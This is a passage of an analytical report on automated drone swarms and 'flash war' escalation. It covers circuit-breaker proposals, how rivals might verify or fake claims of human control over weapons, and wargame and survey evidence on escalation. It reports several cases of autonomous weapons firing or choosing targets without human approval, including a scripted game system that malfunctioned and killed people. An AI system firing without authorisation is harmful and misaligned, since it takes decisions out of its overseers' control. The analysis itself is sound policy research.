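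Altmann and Sauer acknowledge that the two cases differ in an important way, because a stock market has an authority that can enforce common rules and international politics does not. The markets were less organised in 2010 than this implies. Leibowitz (2010), testifying for the New York Stock Exchange's parent company, said that no central mechanism existed to coordinate a market-wide response to a trading problem. But the regulators could summon every exchange and have new rules in place by the summer, and no authority could do the same with two rival navies.

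The exchanges could also undo some of the damage by cancelling some of the sales made at prices as low as a penny a share, but governments cannot reverse the sinking of a ship.

Stopping also has different effects in markets and in battles. Schapiro reported evidence that some firms withdrew from trading after prices fell rapidly, which left fewer buyers and may have made the fall worse. A swarm that stops firing removes one cause of further shooting, although it may leave its owner exposed. Markets also have a natural brake that battles lack, because falling prices eventually attract bargain hunters.

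The time weapons take to reach their targets could slow an exchange. A drone flying at 30 metres a second needs 10 seconds to cross 300 metres. If each swarm fired back only after being hit, the nine salvos in the earlier example would take at least 80 seconds, which might give an alert officer time to order her side to stop. But if the software fired back within half a second of detecting a launch, the ninth salvo would leave within four seconds, with the first drone less than halfway across. Officers could then try to recall the drones in flight, if their radio links still worked.

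By that point both swarms would have nothing left to fire. Unlike traders, who can resell the same contracts repeatedly, a swarm can't reuse a drone that has exploded, so a local exchange ends unless other forces join in. This limits the damage the machines can do by themselves, but it may leave a fleet without its protective screen. Its commander could then feel "use it or lose it" pressure over her ships, even though the automated exchange has ended.

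### Who could call a halt

In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton propose a circuit breaker for war. Their measure of escalation would combine the growth in the number of combatants, the spread of the fighting to new fronts and the variety of weapons. Treaties would require every military AI system to contain a breaker tied to this measure. If the fighting grew too quickly, autonomous weapons and the software that advises commanders would pause or scale back offensive action. Surveillance would continue so that commanders could see what was happening.

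No one can halt a battle for both sides the way a stock exchange can halt trading for everyone, so the proposed treaty would put a circuit breaker in each side's own systems. Each side's software would presumably have to judge the fighting from its own sensors, and two navies in a battle are unlikely to detect the same things. One might halt while the other carried on. A government could also try to trigger its rival's breaker with decoys, or secretly disable its own.

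Brown, Gould and Hamilton expect that an aggressor might achieve its aims while staying below the threshold. They suggest designing the measure to detect subtler aggression and letting defenders respond in proportion. They also accept that a defender might lose a local fight, which they consider better than letting it grow into a wider war, though a government with ships in the strait may disagree.

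Their measure also seems too slow for a clash between swarms. New fronts and new kinds of weapons usually appear over hours or days, while two swarms at close range might fire everything in seconds. Such a breaker could be more useful afterwards, when other forces are about to join the fight.

A navy could halt alone, but it would then take the loss from holding while its rival fires, and that loss drove much of the pressure in the payoff table. The flash crash is a rough parallel. When a share's price moved far enough, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in it, but other exchanges carried on. CME Group described orders moving to those exchanges while shares such as Procter & Gamble continued to fall. CME ran the futures market where the trouble had started, so it had an interest in placing the blame elsewhere, and the official inquiry did not treat the New York exchange's slowdown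 as a dominant cause.

One side can still weaken the exchange without ceasing fire completely, because the exchange needs replies from both swarms. Suppose one swarm fires two shots for each one it receives, while the other fires only one for every four it receives. Each round of replies then produces half as much fire as the last, and one mistaken shot leads to no more than six shots on average. A government could therefore contain the exchange without an agreement, as long as its force can withstand leaving most shots unanswered.

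Rivals could also agree to keep their swarms apart. Altmann and Sauer consider an agreement among the leading military powers to limit encounters between autonomous weapons, especially swarms, and to forbid these weapons from attacking targets such as nuclear weapons. They doubt that any state with autonomous weapons would accept the loss of military capability. A minimum distance in one strait during one crisis would require states to give up much less capability and might be easier to negotiate. It would also give the software more time to distinguish a glint of sunlight from a missile launch.

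### From a clash to a war

Scharre calls the larger danger a "flash war". In Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), he warned that accidents between fast machines could cause conflicts to escalate out of control, and that battlefields lack the circuit breakers that limit flash crashes in stock markets. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he described how, over several decades, the machine-speed fighting of today's ship defences might spread along an entire front, with thousands of drones on each side, leaving commanders able to change the general instructions but not to intervene in time.

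Scharre also points out that a government in a crisis can tell an officer to defend himself but not start a war, and trust him to work out what that means. He doubts that software would understand the consequences in the same way, although he allows that it might.

Even so, a fast clash isn't yet a war. After the nine salvos, 200 drones are gone and the swarms have nothing left to shoot. For the fighting to continue, a person or an automated system has to bring in other forces. If people make that decision, a government must first hear about the clash and conclude that the rival meant it, or that it can't leave the attack unanswered. It must then choose to strike something more valuable, and the rival must choose to strike back. These decisions may take minutes or hours, and either government can stop.

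An article in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, describes two drone incidents that escalated partway toward such a fight. In 2019, Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump ordered a retaliatory strike but cancelled it less than an hour before it was due, partly because he feared escalation. The United States launched cyber-attacks on Iranian radar and missile sites instead.

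The other incident escalated further. In February 2018, Israel shot down an armed Iranian drone that had entered its airspace from Syria, then bombed the base that had launched it. Syrian missiles brought down an Israeli F-16 during the raid, and Israel responded by attacking Syrian air defences and military positions near Damascus. The exchange ended after Russia intervened.

Governments chose each new attack in the 2018 exchange and stopped before a general war, so the Forge article's description of it as uncontrolled escalation seems too strong. The exchange still shows how quickly a fight over a drone can become a fight over crewed aircraft. Both incidents involved weapons under human control, so they can't show how two autonomous swarms would behave. They are better evidence of what governments do after a clash.

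Those governments had time to choose because the next attack needed a human order. The flash crash spread from futures to shares partly because trading programs linked the two markets. Schapiro told the Senate that an order for one share could "ricochet to other markets" and set off automated trades within milliseconds. Armed forces could create similar links. Suppose a coastal battery is authorized to fire on any ship that attacks the swarm, and the rival's missiles are authorized to fire on that battery. A glint of sunlight could then lead to sailors' deaths before either government knew anything was wrong. Without those links, the same mistake might destroy both sides' drones and leave the next decision to people.

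The people making that decision may not believe it was a mistake. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American warship with the automated Aegis combat system, mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter, despite conflicting data, and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. The US government called it an accident, but Iranian leaders treated it as deliberate. An admiral who says her software misread the sunlight may have as much trouble convincing her rival.

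## What do rivals know about each other's automation, and can they check it?

The other side would be more likely to believe an admiral who blames a glint of sunlight if it already knew how she had set up her swarm. Such knowledge also matters before anyone fires. In the payoff table, the admiral's critical risk fell from 57% to 40% when she thought there was an even chance that her rival's drones were automated. Governments form these beliefs from a rival's published rules, its officials' remarks and the way its weapons behave in other wars. The United States publishes more about its rules than China or Russia does, but even an attentive foreign reader would struggle to say how much autonomy American weapons have.

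### What a foreign reader learns from American policy

The Pentagon's directive on autonomy requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to Just Security, American diplomats told the UN in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level depends on where and how a weapon operates. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, describes the directive as more a procedure than a prohibition. An office that wants to build an autonomous weapon must pass a demanding senior review or qualify for an exemption. A Defense Department official called the revision "a clarification, not a major change".

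A foreign analyst can therefore learn how the Pentagon approves such weapons, but not which ones it has approved. Officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Human Rights Watch urged the Pentagon to make its reviews transparent and limit waivers, and pointed out that the directive does not bind the CIA, which has been actively involved in using armed drones. According to Just Security, the natural reading of the directive is that the United States does not currently authorise offensive weapons with full autonomy. But the Pentagon has never said so directly, and one of its projects, an armed jet ski called Whiplash, could eventually become such a weapon.

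Signals about automation became harder to interpret in 2026. The targeting doctrine described in the Bloomberg report carried by NDTV took effect in April without a public announcement. It describes an expected move from systems in which a human initiates an action to systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also warns against relying too heavily on AI and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not provide them. The latest public edition dates from 2018.

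The United States was then already using AI in its war with Iran, including tools from the American company Anthropic. The Pentagon official who assured Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop added that the department's AI does not "autonomously select or strike targets". This is a fairly direct statement about current practice, but it doesn't reveal how long a commander spends on each decision, and a rival may see little difference between a two-second approval and no approval. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that critics told a Washington hearing in September that AI targeting may outpace people's ability to authenticate targets.

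The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set a deadline of 3 September for updating the directive, but by early December there was no public sign of an update. The memorandum requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". Systems with a human either in or on the loop would meet that definition. The president also ordered a classified annex, which might contain strict limits that rivals would be unable to read.

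US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, and a memo of 30 November gave it until 1 October 2027 to reach initial operational capability (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Its stated mission is to build cheap unmanned forces in large numbers and win "the cost exchange", meaning to make the enemy spend more than the United States does. Many of these drones could have remote human pilots or need human approval to fire, but a Chinese planner who knows only the command's name might assume that they operate without human control.

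Pentagon officials do not always know how their own AI projects will be monitored. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed ten officials, each working on a different AI project. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, some were at an early stage, and the principles are nonbinding guidance. Still, a foreign intelligence service can hardly be surer of these answers than the officials in charge.

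### The competitor who is more willing

The clearest American evidence of reciprocal thinking is still Robert Work's remark, quoted by Altmann and Sauer, about "a competitor who is more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are". In 2016 Work presented this as a possibility and admitted that the Pentagon had not worked out its answer. By 2026 the White House was treating it as fact, accusing unnamed competitors in NSPM-11 of using AI and autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". The public text contains no evidence for this accusation.

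The nearest Russian counterpart to Work's remark came earlier, in a 2013 article for a Russian military weekly by Valery Gerasimov, chief of the Russian General Staff. Gerasimov predicted that fully robotic units might soon fight independently, and asked how Russia should fight a robotised enemy and what robots it would need itself. In a December 2015 speech, Work quoted the prediction as a sign that Russia was preparing for a battlefield full of robots, as part of his case for building more robots. Gerasimov's article shows the same habit of planning against an automated opponent, though he did not say that Russia would have to let machines decide when to fire because the Americans would.

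China's armed forces use "intelligentised" to describe warfare in which AI is used throughout sensors, command and weapons. The government's 2019 defence white paper described such warfare as approaching. Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the Chinese military, found in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) that Chinese officers had formed their early ideas partly by studying American programmes closely. Some expected combat to become too fast for people to keep up. This resembles Work's worry about things faster than human reaction, but it is a forecast about technology rather than a claim about American intentions.

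Chinese specialists also worry about escalation. Gregory Allen, an American analyst who met Chinese officials and scholars for *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), heard concerns that military AI would make misperception and unintended escalation more likely because states had no settled norms for using it. One official feared that governments would attack more readily if they had no crews to lose. But Allen also reported that a senior executive at a large Chinese arms company had predicted in a speech that battlefields would have no people on them. An American planner could therefore cite the report as evidence that China is worried about military automation or eager to pursue it, and a cautious planner will probably prepare for a China that is eager.

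The United States might overestimate how far China has got in automating its forces. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University read dozens of Chinese journal articles and found Chinese defence experts describing technical problems that could keep their forces from using AI well. Experts writing for a domestic audience may exaggerate weaknesses to win funding. But if they are right, the United States could be speeding up to match a competitor that is having trouble delegating decisions to machines at all.

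None of these Chinese statements is as direct as Work's, and Gerasimov's comes close only in part. The evidence that each side automates because it expects the other to do so therefore comes more from American statements than from Chinese or Russian ones. This may reflect secrecy as much as a difference in thinking. Chinese and Russian commanders may also want autonomous weapons mainly for reasons largely unrelated to American automation, such as jamming or a shortage of trained crews.

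Russia's weapons reveal more about its use of automation than its doctrine does. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. People had directed it to the station, but the drone then used AI to choose what to hit, probably the propane tanks, according to a New York Times investigation described in Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026). American commanders could reasonably conclude from this that Russia will let software make at least the final choice of target, but they could only guess whether it allows its swarms to start a fight on their own.

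News reports can also overstate a rival's automation. Life.ru, a popular Russian news site, headlined its article on the American targeting doctrine *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* ("The Pentagon will entrust AI with choosing targets for strikes in future wars"). The doctrine says that fully autonomous systems may be required. The article itself kept the "may" and included the Pentagon's assurance that commanders control every decision. The headline doesn't show what the Russian General Staff believes, since its analysts can read English, but politicians and the public may see only the headline.

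### Promises about nuclear weapons, and promises without rivals

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping tried once to correct such beliefs, when they met in Lima in November 2024. The American and Chinese presidents affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments' accounts of the meeting gave this a short passage, which didn't define control or provide a way to check it. The statement still has some value, because each leader told the other that a machine would not make this one decision.

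The two presidents' promise does not cover conventional weapons, so it would not change the situation of either admiral in the strait. It also allows AI in the warning systems and targeting software that inform a nuclear decision. A president who hurriedly ordered a launch because of a machine's warning would still be keeping the promise. Russia was not a party to the statement.

NSPM-11 has made US policy on this point slightly harder to follow by rescinding the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security and its associated guidance. That guidance had barred AI from removing the human from presidential decisions on nuclear use. Congress wrote a similar principle into law in December 2024, so the change probably doesn't signal a new nuclear policy, but a suspicious Chinese analyst could still notice that the US has withdrawn a written assurance.

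The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, covers conventional weapons. More than 50 states have endorsed it. Their commitments include having senior officials oversee high-consequence uses of AI, testing their systems, and being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. These are sensible rules for avoiding accidents, but they don't require a human to approve each attack, and the declaration is not legally binding. The final version dropped an early draft's commitment to human control over nuclear weapons.

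A larger gap is that neither China nor Russia has endorsed the declaration. American allies can learn from it how the United States means to behave, and it may reassure a rival slightly, but it can't reassure Americans about the competitors Work had in mind. It also provides no way to check compliance. Altmann and Sauer made the same complaint about non-binding codes of conduct in general. They added that few states conduct the legal reviews of new weapons that such codes usually call for, and that those that do need not share the results.

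In papers for the UN talks in Geneva, Chinese diplomats called for a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. To fall under the ban, a weapon would have to be lethal, operate without human intervention from start to finish, be impossible to stop once started, kill indiscriminately and develop by itself beyond what people expected. A swarm with an off switch falls outside this definition, so China could comply with such a ban while letting its drones fire without approval. Russian diplomats accept the need for human control but have argued that each state should choose its own form of it. The American phrase about appropriate levels of judgement allows much the same freedom.

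A treaty might set firmer terms. In November 2026, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, but left open whether it would be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach, and that any one member can block a decision because the convention works by consensus. Although Washington and Moscow are suspicious of each other's machines, both apparently value their own freedom to automate more than a limit on the other's, perhaps because neither expects to be able to verify such a limit.

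The United States has also proposed a mechanism for it and China to warn each other about AI incidents, according to dpa-AFX's *AI On Track To 'crowd Out' Human Decision-making In Warfare*. Such warnings could be useful in a crisis, but they would not show either side how the other had set its weapons beforehand.

### A checkbox

Inspectors have usually verified arms control agreements by counting weapons. Satellites can photograph missile silos, and under the last nuclear treaties American and Russian inspectors visited each other's bases to check declared numbers. Altmann and Sauer explain that this does not work for autonomy because a remotely controlled drone and an autonomous one can look identical from the outside. The difference may be a checkbox on an operator's screen, so counting or measuring drones does not reveal whether autonomy is switched on.

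To check a weapon's automation, an inspector would need to read its software. Altmann and Sauer expect every government to refuse, since the code would show an enemy how to beat the weapon. Even if a government agreed, its engineers could restore the old software within minutes of the inspector's departure. Cheating after a missile inspection is harder, because a state that has destroyed a silo needs months to build another, and satellites may notice the work.

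The rival might instead listen for radio signals between a drone and its operator, but it can't reliably tell from them whether a human is making the decisions. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia with small drones, in what is known as Operation Spiderweb. Operators chose the final targets, according to Just Security, but the drones could keep flying towards them after losing the radio signal. Anyone listening after the signal was lost could have mistaken a human's choice for a machine's. The opposite error is just as easy, because a busy radio link may carry only a video feed to a person who has no say in the attack.

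The decision to fire may be made outside the drone. According to Just Security, autonomy is likely to spread across networks of linked platforms, with AI doing much of its work before a weapon is aimed. An inspector could then take a drone apart, find that it fires only on command, and miss the software elsewhere that issues the command.

Newer proposals focus on regulating what rivals can observe. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth suggest that states could limit the physical characteristics of AI-enabled weapons or their observable behaviour. They also consider intrusive inspections and restrictions on computing hardware. A limit on range or payload would reduce what the software could do without regulating the software itself. A minimum distance between the two swarms would limit their behaviour, and both admirals could check it by radar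 every minute.

This seems more promising than trying to verify autonomy itself, at least in a place like the strait. It requires checking only whether the weapon is in a position to do serious harm by surprise, not who decides to use it. It would work less well on land, where a state can hide small drones in buildings or lorries, as Ukraine did to get its drones to the airfields.

### Glass boxes and wreckage

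Altmann and Sauer propose a treaty requiring meaningful human control over selecting and attacking targets, with compliance checked after an attack. Each state would install a "glass box" in every relevant weapon to securely record the sensor data and all the control data that pass between the weapon and its operators. If one state suspected another of using a weapon autonomously in an attack, it could ask for the records. The accused state would give them in encrypted form to an international monitoring organisation, whose investigators would check whether a human had made a decision at the right moment.

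The records would have to resist forgery, since the state under suspicion keeps them. Altmann and Sauer suggest that a tamper-resistant database such as a blockchain might help. One simple method would be for each navy to deposit a short digital fingerprint of its records every day. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the contents, but any later change to the records would produce a different one, so a navy could not secretly rewrite them after a clash. The fingerprint would not prove that the recorder was working properly, or that the person who pressed the button had time to look at the target.

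The admiral most needs to know whether the swarm facing her can fire without approval now. A glass box can't show this, because its records describe attacks that have already taken place. The records would influence a crisis only indirectly, by giving a government that expects investigators to examine them a reason to keep its people in control. That reason is weakest under "use it or lose it" pressure, because a government that expects to lose its fleet within minutes is unlikely to worry much about a later inquiry.

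The records could be more useful in the hours after a first clash. If an admiral could use them to show that her software had fired by mistake, her rival might believe her, whereas Iranian leaders did not believe the American account of the Vincennes. But she would have to get the data to him quickly, including sensor readings that her navy regards as secret.

Investigators can sometimes learn a good deal without a treaty. In Zaporizhzhia, they found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer suited to AI, in the drone's wreckage, along with software that seemed to pick out targets by sight. But wreckage is better evidence of what a weapon could do than of what its operators allowed it to do. In 2021 UN investigators reported that the Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had attacked retreating forces in Libya without a data link to its operator. Some analysts concluded that it had acted autonomously.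 Its manufacturer, STM, rejected that description and says a person is meant to conduct its strikes. A log of the operator's commands could have settled whether the drone acted autonomously.

### Whether to be thought automated

All this assumes that a state with a strict approval rule wants its rival to know about it, and it often should. When the admiral puts the chance of attack at 50%, she fires if she suspects that her rival's drones are automated, but she would hold fire if he could prove that they need approval. He would gain as much from that proof as she would.

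He can't prove it by saying so, because a government that had automated its swarm would be tempted to say the same. Suppose that governments with an approval rule always announce it, and that nine in ten governments without one falsely announce one too. After hearing the announcement, the admiral should lower her estimate that the drones are automated from 50% to about 47%, which raises her critical risk only from 40% to 41%. If he instead takes a measure that only one in ten automated governments would copy, her estimate falls to 9% and her critical risk rises to 53%, which is just enough for her to hold. These figures are invented, like those in the table, but they show why how hard a promise is to fake matters more than its wording.

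Pulling a swarm back out of range can reassure a rival, because a government that planned to rely on a sudden automated attack would lose most of its advantage by doing so. A law may also help, though less. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, wants Congress to write the revised rules on weapons autonomy into law once the Pentagon issues them, which it says would turn "a posture into a clear, credible commitment". A president can't quietly drop a statute the way he can a directive. Rivals would still have to consider waivers, agencies the law doesn't cover, and officers who might break the rules under missile attack.

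A government also has reasons to keep an approval rule secret. An enemy that knows about the rule can infer that the force will be slow to reply, and that jamming its radio links might stop it from replying at all. The government might prefer its rival to expect instant return fire. Whether that expectation would calm the rival depends on which of its own losses it expects automation to increase. If the admiral thinks that automation only makes the other swarm's first strike deadlier, her critical risk drops to 31%. If she also expects it to make the reply to her own attack worse, she has more to lose by firing. An extra loss of 34 whenever she fires, whether or not her rival was going to, would bring her critical risk back to 57%.

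A bluff therefore works best for a force that looks able to hit back but unable to strike first, such as short-range interceptors around a ship. The same bluff about a swarm that can cross the strait would make the admiral more afraid to wait, without giving the bluffer the protection that real automation might. Experiments can partly show how people respond to a threat that they believe a machine will carry out.

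In practice, governments try to convince others both that their weapons are autonomous and that humans control them. Altmann and Sauer note that Britain's Ministry of Defence described its experimental Taranis combat drone as "fully autonomous" and able to defend itself with almost no input from an operator, but also said that its weapons would always be under human control. The two claims may have suited different audiences, one that wanted an impressive aircraft and another that feared killer robots. The Pentagon may also be addressing two audiences when it gives assurances that a human is always in the loop while its doctrine says that one day there may not be.

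## What have wargames and experiments found?

Whether a rival's automation frightens people into firing depends partly on psychology, which researchers can study without waiting for a crisis. In a wargame, players act as leaders or commanders and make decisions as a scenario unfolds. In a survey experiment, people read slightly different versions of the same story and researchers compare their answers. Researchers have also begun having language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, play the leaders. To test the admirals' fear directly, a study would have to change what one side believes about the other's automation and then give that side a chance to fire first.

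### Players who can switch the machines on

Yuna Huh Wong and eight colleagues at RAND ran a wargame with opposing automated forces, which they described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Players put their systems on different autonomous settings during the conflict to signal resolve and commitment. The speed of the systems led to inadvertent escalation.

The payoff table doesn't account for commanders who use the settings as signals. An admiral might let her drones fire without approval because she wants to look determined, even if she isn't afraid. Her rival can't see the setting, so she would have to tell him, and he might take the news as preparation for an attack. Wong and colleagues thought machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to calm things down. Their single exploratory game shows that fast autonomous systems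 can cause escalation nobody wanted, but not how often they would, or whether the same players would have escalated with crewed ships.

Players in a more recent game kept people in charge. In *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, the journalist Keating (2026) described a Hoover Institution game about Taiwan that he had joined the previous autumn. American political staffers and China specialists played senior Chinese military leaders. A naval commander asked them for permission to switch on an AI system that could coordinate the defences of every Chinese ship in the region and open fire on threats. The system had reached 95% accuracy in tests but had never been used in combat.

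Keating's group switched the system on but required a human order before it fired. A few days later in the scripted scenario, the system malfunctioned and killed Americans anyway. Every group of players kept requiring human approval, however dangerous the crisis became.

This counts against the idea that a crisis will push commanders to let machines fire. The evidence is limited, though, because no player risked losing a ship by waiting, and few commanders would want to use a system that had just killed people by mistake. Real Chinese officers might also choose differently from the Americans playing them.

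*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, reports a similar US–China crisis game played by 107 national security experts. Players could let an AI-enabled weapon fire automatically. The researchers varied the weapon's accuracy, its crew's training and China's response, which can show what makes people trust their own weapon. They did not vary whether China's weapons were automated, and neither did the other two games, in which players chose settings for their own machines.

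The Hoover Institution also ran a tabletop game with the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, on encounters between American and Chinese uncrewed craft. According to Breaking Defense, the expert players concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt new safety rules for such encounters even if China refused them, or agreed and then cheated. Their advice fits the earlier arithmetic, in which one restrained swarm could stop a mistaken shot from growing into a battle, but it doesn't measure how well such rules work.

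### Losing a drone

People seem to react more calmly to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft. In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg put groups of national security professionals through similar crises in which some groups lost a crewed aircraft and others lost a drone. Those who lost a drone generally responded with less force. Players were also more willing to send drones into danger than crewed aircraft.

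These results bear on whether an admiral becomes more patient or more reckless when losses matter less. If her rival would react mildly to losing a few drones, a mistaken first shot does her less harm, so *a* falls and firing becomes more tempting. If such a loss would also matter little to her, *b* falls too and she has less reason to hurry. Lin-Greenberg's games are better evidence of how the rival would react, because his players were responding to a loss, not deciding whether to shoot first. The games therefore suggest that a first shot at drones may be more tempting. President Trump's cancelled strike on Iran after the loss of the Global Hawk fits the same pattern.

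However, losing a single remotely piloted reconnaissance drone is very different from losing a swarm that protects a fleet. If losing the swarm exposes the ships, an admiral may react as she would to losing a crewed ship or aircraft. The games also compared drones with crewed aircraft, so they can't show how players would respond to a rival whose drones fire on their own.

RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a doctoral dissertation submitted in 2023, found that robotic weapons had no significant effect on Russian public support for a hypothetical military intervention. Moral arguments had the most influence. In the dissertation's game-theoretic model, however, autonomous weapons could make war more likely by improving the chances of success, lowering economic costs or increasing political benefits. The survey gives little support to the political mechanism, at least in Russia, but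 it can't rule out the other two.

Other games have studied how useful autonomous weapons are in battle. Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020), in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, adapted a commercial board game to include remotely operated and fully autonomous combat vehicles. They studied how the vehicles would perform in small land battles, which take place after a crisis has already turned into fighting.

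### A rival whose AI is unknown

In early 2023, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, tested whether uncertainty about a rival's AI makes people more aggressive. Its study, *Algorithmic Stability*, used two tabletop exercises with 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience. The players led Green, a fictional nuclear power whose ally had a maritime dispute with another nuclear power, Purple.

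The researchers randomly divided the players into two groups. One group knew how Purple's AI capabilities compared with Green's, while the other knew that Purple had AI but not how Purple used it. The rest of their briefings were identical, and Purple's moves followed a script that escalated regardless of what the players did.

In the first round, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24. The average severity of the choices did not differ significantly between the groups. Mid-level measures made up 60% of the uninformed group's responses and 36% of the informed group's, apparently because the uninformed group wanted to probe Purple's capabilities and resolve. The uninformed group chose 4 of the mildest measures, while the informed group chose 10. Players in both groups wanted more surveillance of Purple, though some worried that Purple's software would mistake it for preparation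 for war.

Purple then attacked an airfield and a naval base in the allied country, and the players had to decide which part of Purple's military network to hit. The informed players leaned towards its decision-making systems, hoping to slow the crisis. The uninformed players leaned towards the weapons themselves because they did not know how Purple made its decisions. The difference was not statistically significant, but the uninformed players' reasoning is worrying for the strait. An admiral who can't tell how her rival's software makes decisions may conclude that her safest target is his swarm, which is what he fears she will attack.

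The clearest difference came in the third round, after Purple had struck Green's own satellites, radars and airfields. The informed players chose limited strikes in reply, while the uninformed players chose harsher conventional attacks, arguing that they should "escalate to de-escalate". The difference was statistically significant, yet the two groups gave similar ratings of the risk that their responses would lead to nuclear escalation.

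CSIS took the groups' mostly similar choices as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory, but the experiment was too small to support much confidence in that conclusion. With about 15 players in a group, only a very large difference would show up reliably, such as 20% of one group and 70% of the other choosing a harsh response.

The one significant difference could also be due to chance. CSIS reported at least six comparisons. If knowledge of Purple's AI had made no difference and the comparisons were independent, there would still be about a one in four chance that at least one would appear significant at the 5% level. The 29 players also talked to each other before choosing, so their choices were not independent.

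The informed group thought the two sides' AI was evenly matched, while the uninformed group could imagine that Purple was ahead. The uninformed group's harsher response could therefore reflect fear of being weaker as much as uncertainty. In the game, "AI capabilities" also covered intelligence, diplomacy and planning, but did not include permission for weapons to fire. By the third round Green was already under attack, so its players were choosing how hard to hit back, whereas the admiral in the strait is deciding whether to fire first.

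### A threat that a machine will carry out

*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) varied whether a rival's weapons would fire automatically. British participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Vladimir Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. Putin kept control of the launch in one version, while in the other Russia's AI systems would launch automatically once sensors detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. Both versions said that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

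Schwartz and Horowitz ran the experiment on two samples of the public and one of British MPs. The table shows what changed when a machine controlled the launch.

| | 800 members of the public, 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | 117 MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought nuclear use more likely if NATO acted | Yes, by 12 points | Yes | No significant change |
| Less willing to defy the threat | Yes | No significant change | Yes, slightly |
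| Thought accidental nuclear use more likely | Yes, by 13 points | Yes | No significant change |

The first sample read that a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz later dropped that wording because it might have exaggerated the contrast. The MPs read both versions of the threat and were about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying the automated one, though they thought it hardly more likely to end in nuclear use. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved, since nobody can bargain with a computer. The MPs may also have thought backing down would be easier to explain to voters.

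People who faced an automated threat were, if anything, more cautious. This doesn't contradict the argument that a rival's automation makes people fire sooner, because that argument concerns a different kind of threat. The Russian system retaliated if NATO acted, so it raised *a*, the loss from moving first. The admiral fears an automated swarm because it raises *b*, the loss from waiting. The experiment therefore supports the idea that a machine that can only retaliate may calm a rival, but it can't show how people would respond to a machine that might strike first.

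The public's fear of accidents could instead give people more reason to strike first, because those who expect a rival's system to fire by mistake would assign a higher value to *p*. The survey could not detect this effect because it asked about defending Estonia and did not offer the option of destroying the Russian launchers first.

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, wrote that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. This slightly overstates their results, because each effect fell short of statistical significance in one of the three samples. But their main worry does not depend on large effects. They warn that a government could use a system like the Soviet Perimeter, which was meant for retaliation, to protect a conquest. It would then be automating to gain an advantage, even if it did not expect its rival to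 automate.

### Believing the computer

An admiral may rely mostly on software to judge whether an attack has begun. Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system too much and stop checking its reports, as people did in the experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick. The usual military example is the Patriot missile crews who shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, examined who is most prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated systems. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either a human or an AI. People who knew the least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, while those who knew a little relied on it too much. This over-reliance levelled off among people who knew the most. A short training course could therefore leave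 an officer more trusting of AI than no training would.

The participants were not officers under attack, and their wrong answers had no military consequences. A frightened crew might check the software more carefully, or might rely on it because there is no time to check. Horowitz and Kahn also varied the advice participants received, not their beliefs about an enemy's weapons. Their result is relevant to *p*, the chance of attack that an admiral believes she faces. If she accepts whatever her warning software reports, a false reading of 90% could make her fire even if her own force can survive a first strike.

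### Language models as heads of state

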